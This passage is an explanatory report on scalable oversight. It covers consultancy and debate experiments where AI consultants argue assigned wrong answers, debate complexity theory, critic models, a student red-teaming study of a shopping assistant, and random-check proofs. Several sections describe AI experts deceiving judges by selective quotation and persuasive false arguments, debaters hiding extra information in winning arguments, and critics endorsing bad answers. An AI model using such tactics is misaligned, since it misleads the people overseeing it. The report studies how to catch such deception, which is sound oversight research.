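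The scores measure whether the questions were well formed, not whether they caught faults. In one example, the explanation said that a friend who discussed nail polish was interested in stereotypically feminine activities, and the follow-up question asked whether discussing nail polish implied such an interest. The question met every criterion, but a model that has just given that explanation will probably agree, whether or not its choice depended on one friend being gay and the other bisexual. Swapping those two words and rerunning the original question would be a better test of bias. Villa and colleagues did not assess the quality of the explanations, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate for Cross-Examiner.

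### Questioning an expert who may be wrong

In consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, and a judge who lacks the expert's information asks questions. Researchers have used it mainly as a baseline for debate, where a second expert argues the other side. The next section compares the two. Consultancy is the closest thing to an experiment on how well people question a model that may be misleading them.

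*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The judge saw a question about the story and two possible answers, but not the story. The consultant had read the story and defended one answer, which was correct half the time. In each round, the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge replied with questions or comments, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop.

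Nineteen people took part, 12 of them from New York University's debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 74 per cent of the 96 sessions with human consultants. When consultants defended the wrong answer, they deceived the judge in 40 per cent of sessions.

The judges were also overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored them with the formula

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

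A judge who said 50 per cent at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges with human consultants averaged −1.24, so on average they would have done better not to ask anything. This is partly due to the penalty for extra rounds, but the formula also lowers the score far more for a confident mistake than it raises it for a confident right answer.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right in 80 per cent of 76 sessions. They did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent), apparently because its lies were unconvincing or it inadvertently gave good arguments for the right answer. This advantage is unlikely to last as models improve. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one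 most likely to persuade a judge. Judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Those judges were language models, but the human judges in the same paper also struggled with consultants that defended the wrong answer.

### What judges asked

Michael and colleagues held regular sessions in which participants went over their mistakes and shared tactics. These are some of the tactics for judges:

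| Request to the consultant | Why a judge might make it |
|---|---|
| Expand a quotation | The consultant may have cut something important from either side of it. |
| Quote particular lines, including parts of the story not yet covered | The judge, not the consultant, chooses what to reveal. |
| Give evidence against the other answer | This leaves less room to reply that the story does not mention it. |
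| Respond to the judge's own account of how the other answer could be true | The consultant has to look for evidence to rebut it, which may expose a lie. |

Asking directly for evidence for the other answer was less promising, because a dishonest consultant could say there was none. Participants also advised consultants defending the wrong answer to seem cooperative, and warned judges not to trust a consultant just for engaging with their questions. Nobody tested which tactics worked best.

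The choice of follow-up question can matter a lot, as in one example from *The Cool War*. A Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents, and the judge has to decide why. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. A human consultant defended the wrong answer, that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, by quoting his remark that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge's first reply was "go for it", and the consultancy did not lead that judge to the right answer.

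Another judge, who heard a debate on the same question, had to ask one debater twice for the whole passage between two quotations. The passage included a sentence in which Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, and the opposing debater had already quoted a later line in which he leaves it in a stolen car. The genuine quotations had supported the wrong answer only because the debater had left out the text between them.

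### Why their questions failed

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of each wrong judgement in the sessions with human consultants, and a judgement could have more than one cause. In 52 per cent of the wrong judgements (about 13 of the roughly 25 implied by the error rate), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. False intuitions misled the judge in 24 per cent, and the judge missed a clear argument in 20 per cent.

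Khan and colleagues found the same main problem in a larger experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the consultant. Their 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, about half in three-round consultancies and half in debates. The judges were wrong in 22 per cent of consultancies. Khan and colleagues attributed 74 per cent of those errors to the judge failing to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 14 per cent of the errors, the judge accepted the consultant's answer despite seeing no plausible evidence.

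These figures are percentages, as the paper labels them, not counts. If they were counts, the 67 listed for poor use of evidence in debates would exceed the total number of wrong judgements there, which is about 58 based on the error rates. The error rates also imply roughly 100 wrong judgements in consultancies, about 75 of which involved this failure.

When a judge asks for contrary evidence, an honest consultant and a dishonest one may both reply that the story has none. If they are about equally likely to say this, the reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives the judge little evidence about which kind of consultant they are dealing with. Khan and colleagues similarly observe, without the mathematics, that a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

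The consultant also influences what the judge asks next. A judge who has seen three quotations tends to ask about those three, but the evidence that matters may be in a chapter the consultant never mentioned. Similarly, a reviewer who asks follow-up questions about an explanation starts from the topics the model chose. The judge can avoid this by asking about parts of the story the consultant skipped, and participants in Michael and colleagues' study suggested choosing some of those parts at random.

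Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between human judges who questioned the consultant themselves and those who only read a finished transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. When language models were the judges, their accuracy in consultancies rose with more rounds of questioning, up to six. Consultants on both sides became less persuasive, and Khan and colleagues suspect this was because the judges became less deferential.

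All these judges were deciding which answer was right, not whether an explanation was faithful, and they could not read the story. Someone reviewing a cited source usually can read it, which gives them an advantage over the judges. Someone reviewing faithfulness is in a position closer to the judges', because no reviewer can read the process that produced an answer. But the error rates from consultancy do not carry over to ordinary reviewing, because most models are not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time.

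### Inconsistency by chance

Many follow-up questions are meant to reveal contradictions, but language models can give different answers to the same question by chance. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that random variation may explain some of the inconsistencies their system looks for.

The reviewer can repeat the question in several fresh chats. The table compares rules for how many failed predictions should count as a flag. The sound model is hypothetical and breaks its rule in 10 per cent of runs. The faulty model is Gemini in the river example, where it got the swapped question wrong in 63 per cent of runs. The calculation assumes that runs are independent.

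| Flag the explanation if the prediction fails in | Sound model flagged | River model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only run | 10% | 63% |
| At least 1 of 5 runs | 41% | 99% |
| At least 2 of 5 runs | 8% | 93% |
| At least 3 of 5 runs | 1% | 73% |

Flagging an explanation after two failures in five runs catches more cases and rejects fewer sound explanations than relying on a single run. Flagging after any failure catches almost every case but rejects many sound explanations.

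None of these experiments compared fresh chats with repeated questions in one chat, so the case for fresh chats rests on the reasoning that a model that can see its earlier reply may simply repeat it. Khan and colleagues provide some evidence on repetition. Pooling several human judges' verdicts on the same question raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, in consultancies as well as debates. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same consultancies several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy fell by up to half a percentage point. Repetition averages out chance errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

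### Consistent but false

A model that always gives the same wrong answer will pass any test of consistency. Suppose the rail company's chatbot says that passengers can claim for delays of 60 minutes or more, when the real threshold is 30. The reviewer asks about delays of 50 and 70 minutes, and the chatbot says that only the second qualifies. Both answers fit its rule, and it gives the same answers in five new chats. The reviewer has learned that the chatbot follows its stated rule, but would have to read the company's policy to find out that the rule is wrong.

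Khan and colleagues' experiments give some support for checking against a fixed record of this kind. Their software marked whether each quotation matched the story. When they removed the quotations and left only arguments, GPT-4-Turbo was a less accurate judge, because experts on the wrong side could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations. They did not repeat this comparison with human judges, but in a survey during the project, 81 per cent of the judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

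Even certified quotations show only the passages that someone chose. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants used about 80 per cent of their quotation allowance in each round but revealed only about 6 per cent of the story over a whole session. Those defending the wrong answer still deceived judges in 40 per cent of sessions. A reviewer who can open the source could look beyond the model's quotations by searching for the answer that the model rejected and reading a few passages chosen at random.

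## When a second model points to what the human should check

In consultancy, the judge sees only what one expert chooses to show. Debate adds a second expert, who argues for the other answer and benefits from exposing what the first got wrong or left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot evaluate directly. Each model wins only if the judge rejects its opponent's answer, so its best strategy is to attack the claim its opponent is least able to defend. The human can then judge that one claim instead of the whole argument. A critic model also looks for flaws in an answer, but it doesn't have to defend another one.

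### One disputed step

Suppose the rail company asks a model how much it owes eight passengers for a delay. The model adds their claims in pairs, adds the results in pairs, and reports a total of £94.

| Stage | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Claims | 12, 7, 20, 5, 9, 14, 11, 6 |
| First sums | 12 + 7 = 19; 20 + 5 = 25; 9 + 14 = 33; 11 + 6 = 17 |
| Second sums | 19 + 25 = 44; 33 + 17 = 50 |
| Total | 44 + 50 = 94 |

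The right total is £84. A second model, rewarded for finding mistakes, redoes all seven sums and points to 9 + 14 = 33. The reviewer checks that sum and rejects the first model's total without having to work out the correct one.

The method works because the total can be wrong only if at least one sum is wrong. If all seven sums are right, the reviewer will find that whichever sum the second model names is correct. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to trust either model. With 1,024 claims there would be 1,023 sums, and the reviewer would still check only one. Researchers call this procedure cross-examination.

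The reviewer has to rely on the second model to check properly. If it misses the mistake, or isn't rewarded for reporting it, the reviewer will accept £94.

### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate a judge needs to read. They treat a question as a function f that takes n bits (zeros and ones) and has the answer 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing bits. The judge reads some of the bits in the question and the debate, choosing each one in light of the bits already read, and then gives a verdict. A protocol is valid if the debater with the right answer can always win, whatever the other one writes. The debate query complexity of f is then

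DQC(f) = the smallest ℓ for which some valid protocol has the judge read at most ℓ bits

The definition puts no limit on the length of the debate, only on how much of it the judge reads.

Cross-examination gives an upper limit. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates, each combining two bits into one, computes the answer. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the second names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs:

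DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a circuit of 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits. Ten of them specify where the judge should look, and only three are about the step itself.

Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

The theorem states that two classes of questions are the same. The left side is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, if it also receives a helper text that depends only on n and whose length is limited in the same way. The right side is the class of questions for which a judge needs to read at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. Irving and colleagues had already shown that debates of manageable length can settle every question in PSPACE, the version of the class without the helper text, but their judge might have to read the whole debate. To shorten the judge's work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have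 the first debater also write out the judge's checking procedure step by step, so that the second debater can point to one bad step.

The judge cannot read much less than this. If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because all the possible results of ℓ readings can lead the judge to fewer than 2^ℓ different places in total. A judge who picks places at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

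Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the result with a question of a million bits. They say it takes only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but 20 is roughly the minimum for a question of that length. The upper limit rises with the size of the computation, and it is about 63 for a circuit with n³ gates. Even 63 bits is a tiny share of such a debate.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a judge who follows a fixed rule known to everyone and never makes a mistake. (At one point the paper defines the debaters as unable to see the question, but its proofs work only if they can.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold with debaters with limited computing power or a judge whose workings nobody can inspect, and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

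The theory also counts bits, but the time a person needs to check them depends on what they mean. Checking 9 + 14 takes a second, while checking whether a statistical assumption is justified might take a week, even if it is the only disputed step.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

The second model found the mistake in the compensation total by redoing every sum. A longer argument may contain too many steps for that, or steps that are too hard. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, credit Beth Barnes with pointing out in 2020 that a debater can cheaply produce a false argument that its opponent cannot cheaply refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. (This team is not the one that looked for steps written after a model had settled on its answer.)

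Suppose a model defends a false claim with an argument that holds only if all 1,000 of its supporting claims are true. One of them is false, and checking any one would take a day of computing. The second model may be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify the false supporting claim. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and otherwise the reviewer will check a true claim and accept the argument. The reviewer could instead reject any argument this long, but that would also reject an honest model's argument with 1,000 true claims.

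In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate, which avoids the problem for stable arguments, meaning those where a few small errors in the supporting claims would not overturn the conclusion. Li and colleagues describe two weaknesses. The protocol guarantees honest answers on average over many questions, so it could still fail on a particular one. Also, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply depends on the strategy, possibly in a complicated way, which makes it harder to train a model to find it.

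Li and colleagues published a different protocol for the same class of arguments in October 2026. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the first model lists 66 as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet them, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. The second model picks one of the 66 at random, so it has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about one in four) of picking one of these wrongly listed papers without having to identify them first.

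Now suppose the first model counts only 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the claim. One error among those 50 would reverse the result, and the second model might have to check them all to find it. Under the new protocol, the second model can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the first model loses immediately.

To measure sensitivity, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Give each supporting claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in any group of claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total of all the weights:

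ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

The second model picks claim i with probability tᵢ / ρ. If the conclusion is wrong, the wrongly judged claims form one of those groups, so the second model has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrongly judged claim. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, the best weight for each of the 66 is 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, ρ is 50. For an argument in which all q claims must be true, ρ is q.

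The first model then has to defend the chosen claim with further supporting claims, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a human can judge. If the top claim is false, the claim the human judges will also be false with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of layers. With three layers and a ρ of 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false claim 99 per cent of the time. If each claim had 99 supporting claims, checking every claim in the bottom layer would take 970,299 judgements.

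Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, consulting it without seeing how it works. In the same example, being right 99 per cent of the time takes at least 63 human judgements, even when the whole tree of claims is visible and an honest second model helps. Doing much better would require some assumption about how people judge. They think it implausible that anyone could in effect read the code behind human judgement, though a weaker assumption might be enough.

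An honest model can also lose under this protocol. It is sure to win only if it knows the right answers to the supporting claims and can arrange them into an argument that still holds despite a few errors. A single wrong step can break a proof, and the same is true of much of the reasoning text that models write, including the argument about the Ajay River. Short chains of steps are not a problem, because the second model can check every step. But if a true claim can be supported only by a long chain of hard steps, the protocol will raise a false alarm and reject the claim.

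Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different arguments can win the same debate, so even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose an argument that also conveys something unrelated to the question.

### People as judges

People judge debates under conditions very different from these. In each of the two experiments on science-fiction stories, judges were right ten percentage points more often after debates than after consultancies. They were right in 84 per cent of Michael and colleagues' debates between human experts and 88 per cent of Khan and colleagues' debates between AI experts.

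The opposing debater in those experiments could quote lines that the first debater had left out, as with the Russian spy's invoice. This helps a judge who cannot see the story, but a reviewer with access to the source may gain less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage in earlier work shrank when judges could see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

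Two later experiments asked people about facts they already had opinions on. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The models could cite reference sources, and the participants could ask questions. Each method had 448 sessions.

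Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or only paid for exploratory research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side in three short turns. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

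| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.25% → 48.75% |

Rahman and colleagues' consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right. About half of the judges who started with the right answer switched when it argued for a wrong one, and three-quarters of those who started with the wrong answer switched when it argued for the right one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates, so adding a second debater seems to have helped them keep a correct answer.

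For sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance. The p-value is 0.2 in the paper's text and below 0.01 in a figure caption, but the numbers of sessions cannot support the lower value.

The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the total sample of 507 suggests, because that total covers five experiments. The percentages in the table come from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who had a consultancy. The number of right answers rose from 38 to 53 with debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 41 to 39 with consultancy. But the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. If we compare only the final scores, 53 of 92 against 39 of 80, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

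Their other experiments suggest how an organisation might use several reviewers. When groups read a debate and then voted, the share of correct group decisions rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. In groups that discussed the debate instead, individual accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. So the improvement came from reading the debate and pooling separate judgements, and discussion added nothing. After a debate, 74 per cent of people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61 per cent overall. An organisation could use these ratings to decide which cases need another check.

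These experiments measured whether people's final judgements were right, so none of them shows that a second model helps people choose what to check. Carro and colleagues' participants read finished debates, so the models had already picked every point of dispute. Rahman and colleagues' judges could question either side, but the accuracy figures combine the effect of their questions with the effect of hearing two arguments. A second debater can also help by supplying facts or by making the judge less trusting of the first. To test whether a model helps people choose what to check, researchers would have to give two groups the same faulty explanation and the same amount of time, have a model name a step to inspect for only one group, and record how often each group inspected the faulty step.

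### Critiques written by models

A critic comes closer to that design because it is mainly meant to point out flaws. Elasky and colleagues trace this work to Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer programs, though they sometimes described problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. As models improve, criticism will keep up only if their skill as critics grows at least as fast as the difficulty of criticising their answers.

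Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, using weaker models in place of human judges. A stronger model answered each question and argued for its answer. A critic, another copy of that model, agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard from the answering model but not a critic. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, as a reviewer of an explanation usually can.

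In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself.

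| Pair (answering model and judge) | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic helped** | | |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| **Critic made no difference** | | |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

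The lower rates in the last two rows are a warning for human review, even though the judges were models. A critique can direct a reviewer to a step, but the reviewer may also mistake it for a finished check, summarise it and move on. The study cannot show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairs and both conditions fail in the same two.

The critics mostly erred by endorsing bad answers and seldom invented objections. A critic's approval would therefore be riskier for a human reviewer than its objections, because only an objection gives the reviewer something to check. This is the opposite of the earlier work's concern about invented flaws, and it may not hold for other critics or tasks.

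A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal left the scores about the same. The study did not test whether human reviewers respond in the same way. If they do, an organisation could show them one short objection instead of a full debate.

A model is not a safe replacement for the human judge. Carro and colleagues also had models judge their debates. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

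### Suggested scenarios and flagged failures

A second model can help before a check, by proposing what to try, and afterwards, by pointing out what went wrong. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of help with 71 students, most of whom had never audited an AI system. The students tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, for example by getting it to recommend something dangerous or invent a product's specifications. Each student had 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half started with the AI help.

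One AI agent suggested messages for the student to send to the assistant. For example, it might suggest that the student pose as someone whose mother cannot afford her medication and ask which supplements her mother could take to control her blood sugar. Another agent read the finished conversation and flagged any failure, with its type and severity. A third drafted the report. Students could edit or ignore anything the agents produced.

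| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful messages, all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With AI help, the students tried more strategies and products, but the small increase in the types of failure they looked for was not statistically significant. As a group, they had already covered every strategy and type of failure on the researchers' lists without help. With the AI's suggestions, more students tried the less obvious strategies, and the median number of students who tried a given strategy rose from 10 to 21.5.

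Consistent with Rothe and colleagues' work, 24 students commented that the suggestions had led them to consider attacks they might not have thought of. But six described being steered, including one who wrote that after using a few suggestions, they began to write prompts "that followed a similar style". Another student found the suggestions helpful when short of ideas but less helpful when they already had a plan.

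Imitating the suggestions may still have helped students. Messages they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time in the session with AI help and 4.4 per cent of the time in the session without it. The suggested messages succeeded 19.1 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than the 12.9 per cent for students' own messages in the same session. But students who chose to write their own messages despite having suggestions may have been more capable, so the comparison cannot show that they learned from the suggestions.

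The larger risk of narrowing comes from the lists the agents used. The agent that suggested messages drew on 12 strategies, and the one that flagged failures looked for eight types and reported only the main one in each conversation. Students would have to notice for themselves any failure outside those types, or a second failure in the same conversation. Park and colleagues measured variety using the same lists, so they could not tell from their results whether the help drew attention away from anything the lists left out.

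The flags had more influence than the suggestions. The agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 turns with AI help, or 89 per cent. The student recorded the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of those turns, and the same severity in 222. But Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 messages as successful attacks, so at least 224 flags were on turns that did not count as successes. The two counts may use different standards, since an attack had to produce the failure it was aimed at, but such a wide gap suggests that many flags were false alarms or trivial. Some students complained that the agent reported harmless replies.

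Students rated 43 per cent of turns as high or critical in severity with AI help, compared with 14 per cent without it. The suggested messages may have caused some of this increase by provoking worse behaviour. Students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged, and one wrote that they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". All three agents were available in the same session, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

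The students saw the flags before they recorded their own verdicts. Under the rail company's script, the reviewer decides the claim before reading the explanation. Auditors could likewise record a verdict on each conversation before opening the flags. They would lose some of the time the agent saves, but a match between their verdict and the agent's would then be evidence that the flag was right.

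## Random checks and what passing them proves

A second model can point a reviewer to a fault, but it can miss the fault or point somewhere else. A reviewer who chooses checks at random doesn't need a second model, and the model under review cannot predict where the reviewer will look. If the reviewer also knows how likely a random check is to hit a fault, they can calculate how much a run of passed checks proves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make this calculation for a person who reviews a claim from a single model and sometimes makes mistakes.

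### A conference schedule

In their main example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser has fixed records of when each speaker and room is available. Before asking the model anything, the organiser breaks the claim into a list of requirements. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, which gives ten requirements for ten sessions. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions adds two more, because the two sessions must not clash over a room or over a speaker. The total is 100 requirements, or J in general. The list resembles the scripts described earlier, except that it covers everything that could make the claim false.

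In each round, the organiser draws one of the J requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee is scheduled to give a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sit on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that Lee's sessions do not clash, the check fails whatever the model replies, because the recorded times overlap. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so each draw has at least a 1 in J chance of exposing it.

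This works only if the organiser writes the list, the schedule and records stay fixed, and each draw is independent of the earlier ones. If the model wrote the list, it could leave out Lee's two sessions.

### Counting the evidence

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. For the schedule, q is 1 − 1/J, or 0.99. The organiser may misread a time, so let c be the lowest chance that they perform a check correctly. A false claim then fails each check with probability at least c(1 − q).

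The organiser's evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by

1 / (1 − c(1 − q))

The organiser rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If time runs out first, the claim also counts as rejected, although nobody has shown it to be false.

With J = 100 and c = 0.9, each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/0.991, or about 1.009. If δ is 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20, which takes 332 passed checks in a row.

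This keeps false acceptances to at most 5 per cent on average. Suppose 1,000 schedules all contain conflicts and each starts with one point of evidence, for a total of 1,000 points. In every round, some schedules fail and lose all their points, while the rest gain a little. The multiplier is small enough that, on average, the gains never exceed the losses, so the expected total never rises above 1,000. The organiser accepts only schedules with at least 20 points, and so can accept at most 50 of the 1,000 on average.

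The argument still holds if the model changes tactics between rounds or if some checks are stronger than others. The organiser can also watch the running total and stop at any time, as long as they accept only when the total is 20 or above.

The rule limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5 per cent, but the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how common false claims are. Reaching 20 therefore does not mean that the claim is 95 per cent likely to be true. If 900 of 1,000 schedules had conflicts, the organiser might accept 45 of them. Even if the organiser also accepted all 100 sound schedules, 31 per cent of the accepted schedules would have conflicts.

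### The cost of more checks

The 332 checks are more than three times the number of requirements on the list. Zhang and colleagues point out that an organiser who never made mistakes could settle the claim by checking all 100 requirements once. With c at 0.9, going through the list once could miss a single conflict one time in ten. Going through it twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict at most one time in a hundred. Random draws take longer because they repeat some requirements before reaching others, so they are a poor choice for a list short enough to check in full.

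As with a longer script, every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The organiser might mistake two back-to-back sessions for a clash, or the model might cite the wrong record. If a is the lowest chance that the model replies adequately, the chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least

(a × c)ⁿ

With a perfect model and c at 0.9, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule falls below one half after seven checks and is practically zero after 332. The real chance could be higher, because the formula assumes every mistake causes a rejection, and an organiser who misreads a time may still record a pass. But guaranteeing an 80 per cent chance would require the organiser to make a mistake in no more than about one check in 1,300.

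A review can therefore be too short or too long. Another of their examples assumes that a false claim passes a correctly performed check at most 20 per cent of the time, and that the reviewer performs the first check correctly at least 98.5 per cent of the time. That minimum falls by a tenth of a percentage point with each further check. A reviewer who wants to accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and reject at most 20 per cent of true ones can then use anywhere from 2 to 11 checks.

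### Mixing random draws with suspicions

Zhang and colleagues allow an organiser to look into something odd if the organiser fixes, before each round, the probability that the next check will be a random draw. In rounds without a random draw, the organiser can ask about anything. Nobody knows how likely those questions are to expose a conflict, so the calculation assumes that they never do.

Making half the rounds random halves each round's guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. The table shows the effect for 100 requirements and δ = 0.05.

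| Rounds that are random draws | Chance of a correct check (c) | Passed checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 299 |
| All | 0.9 | 332 |
| Half | 0.9 | 665 |
| One in five | 0.9 | 1,663 |

About 332 of the 665 rounds would be random. The organiser needed those anyway, so the other half are additional. Every passed round adds the same small amount of evidence, whichever kind of question it used, because the calculation averages over both kinds. The model must not be able to tell which questions are random, or it could treat them differently.

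An organiser who follows a good suspicion could find Lee's clash in the first round and reject the schedule at once. The calculation leaves out this benefit only because nobody can guarantee it. But checks based on suspicion can also go wrong, so adding them makes it harder to accept a sound schedule.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines chance and judgement for a different purpose, to estimate an average. As each item arrives, an auditor sees the verdicts of several inexpensive model judges and decides at random whether to send the item to a person. The probability can change from item to item, within a long-run budget. The estimate has a guarantee that holds whenever the auditor stops. An organisation could use this method to learn how often a model's explanations are sound, but not to decide whether to accept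 a particular one.

### Checks that cover the whole claim

The schedule needs so many checks because each one covers only a hundredth of the claim. For some claims, a single random check can cover everything. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two grids of numbers, called matrices A and B, and claims that the result is C. Multiplying them again would be slow, but a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 is much quicker:

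1. Choose a random column of zeros and ones, t.
2. Multiply B by t, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ.

Here is a small case in which the last number in C should be 50, but the model wrote 51:

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 51)

If t is (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the reviewer catches the mistake. If t is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43) and the reviewer misses it. The reviewer catches this mistake whenever the second number in t is 1, which happens half the time. Any mistake in C has at least a one-in-two chance of being caught, however large the matrices are. Five checks, performed perfectly, would miss a mistake at most once in 32 times.

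The full example uses 20-by-20 matrices and compares five of these checks with one complete multiplication. The reviewer can spend the same total effort on either method, with the same calculating tool, and wants to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones.

| | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
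| One complete multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

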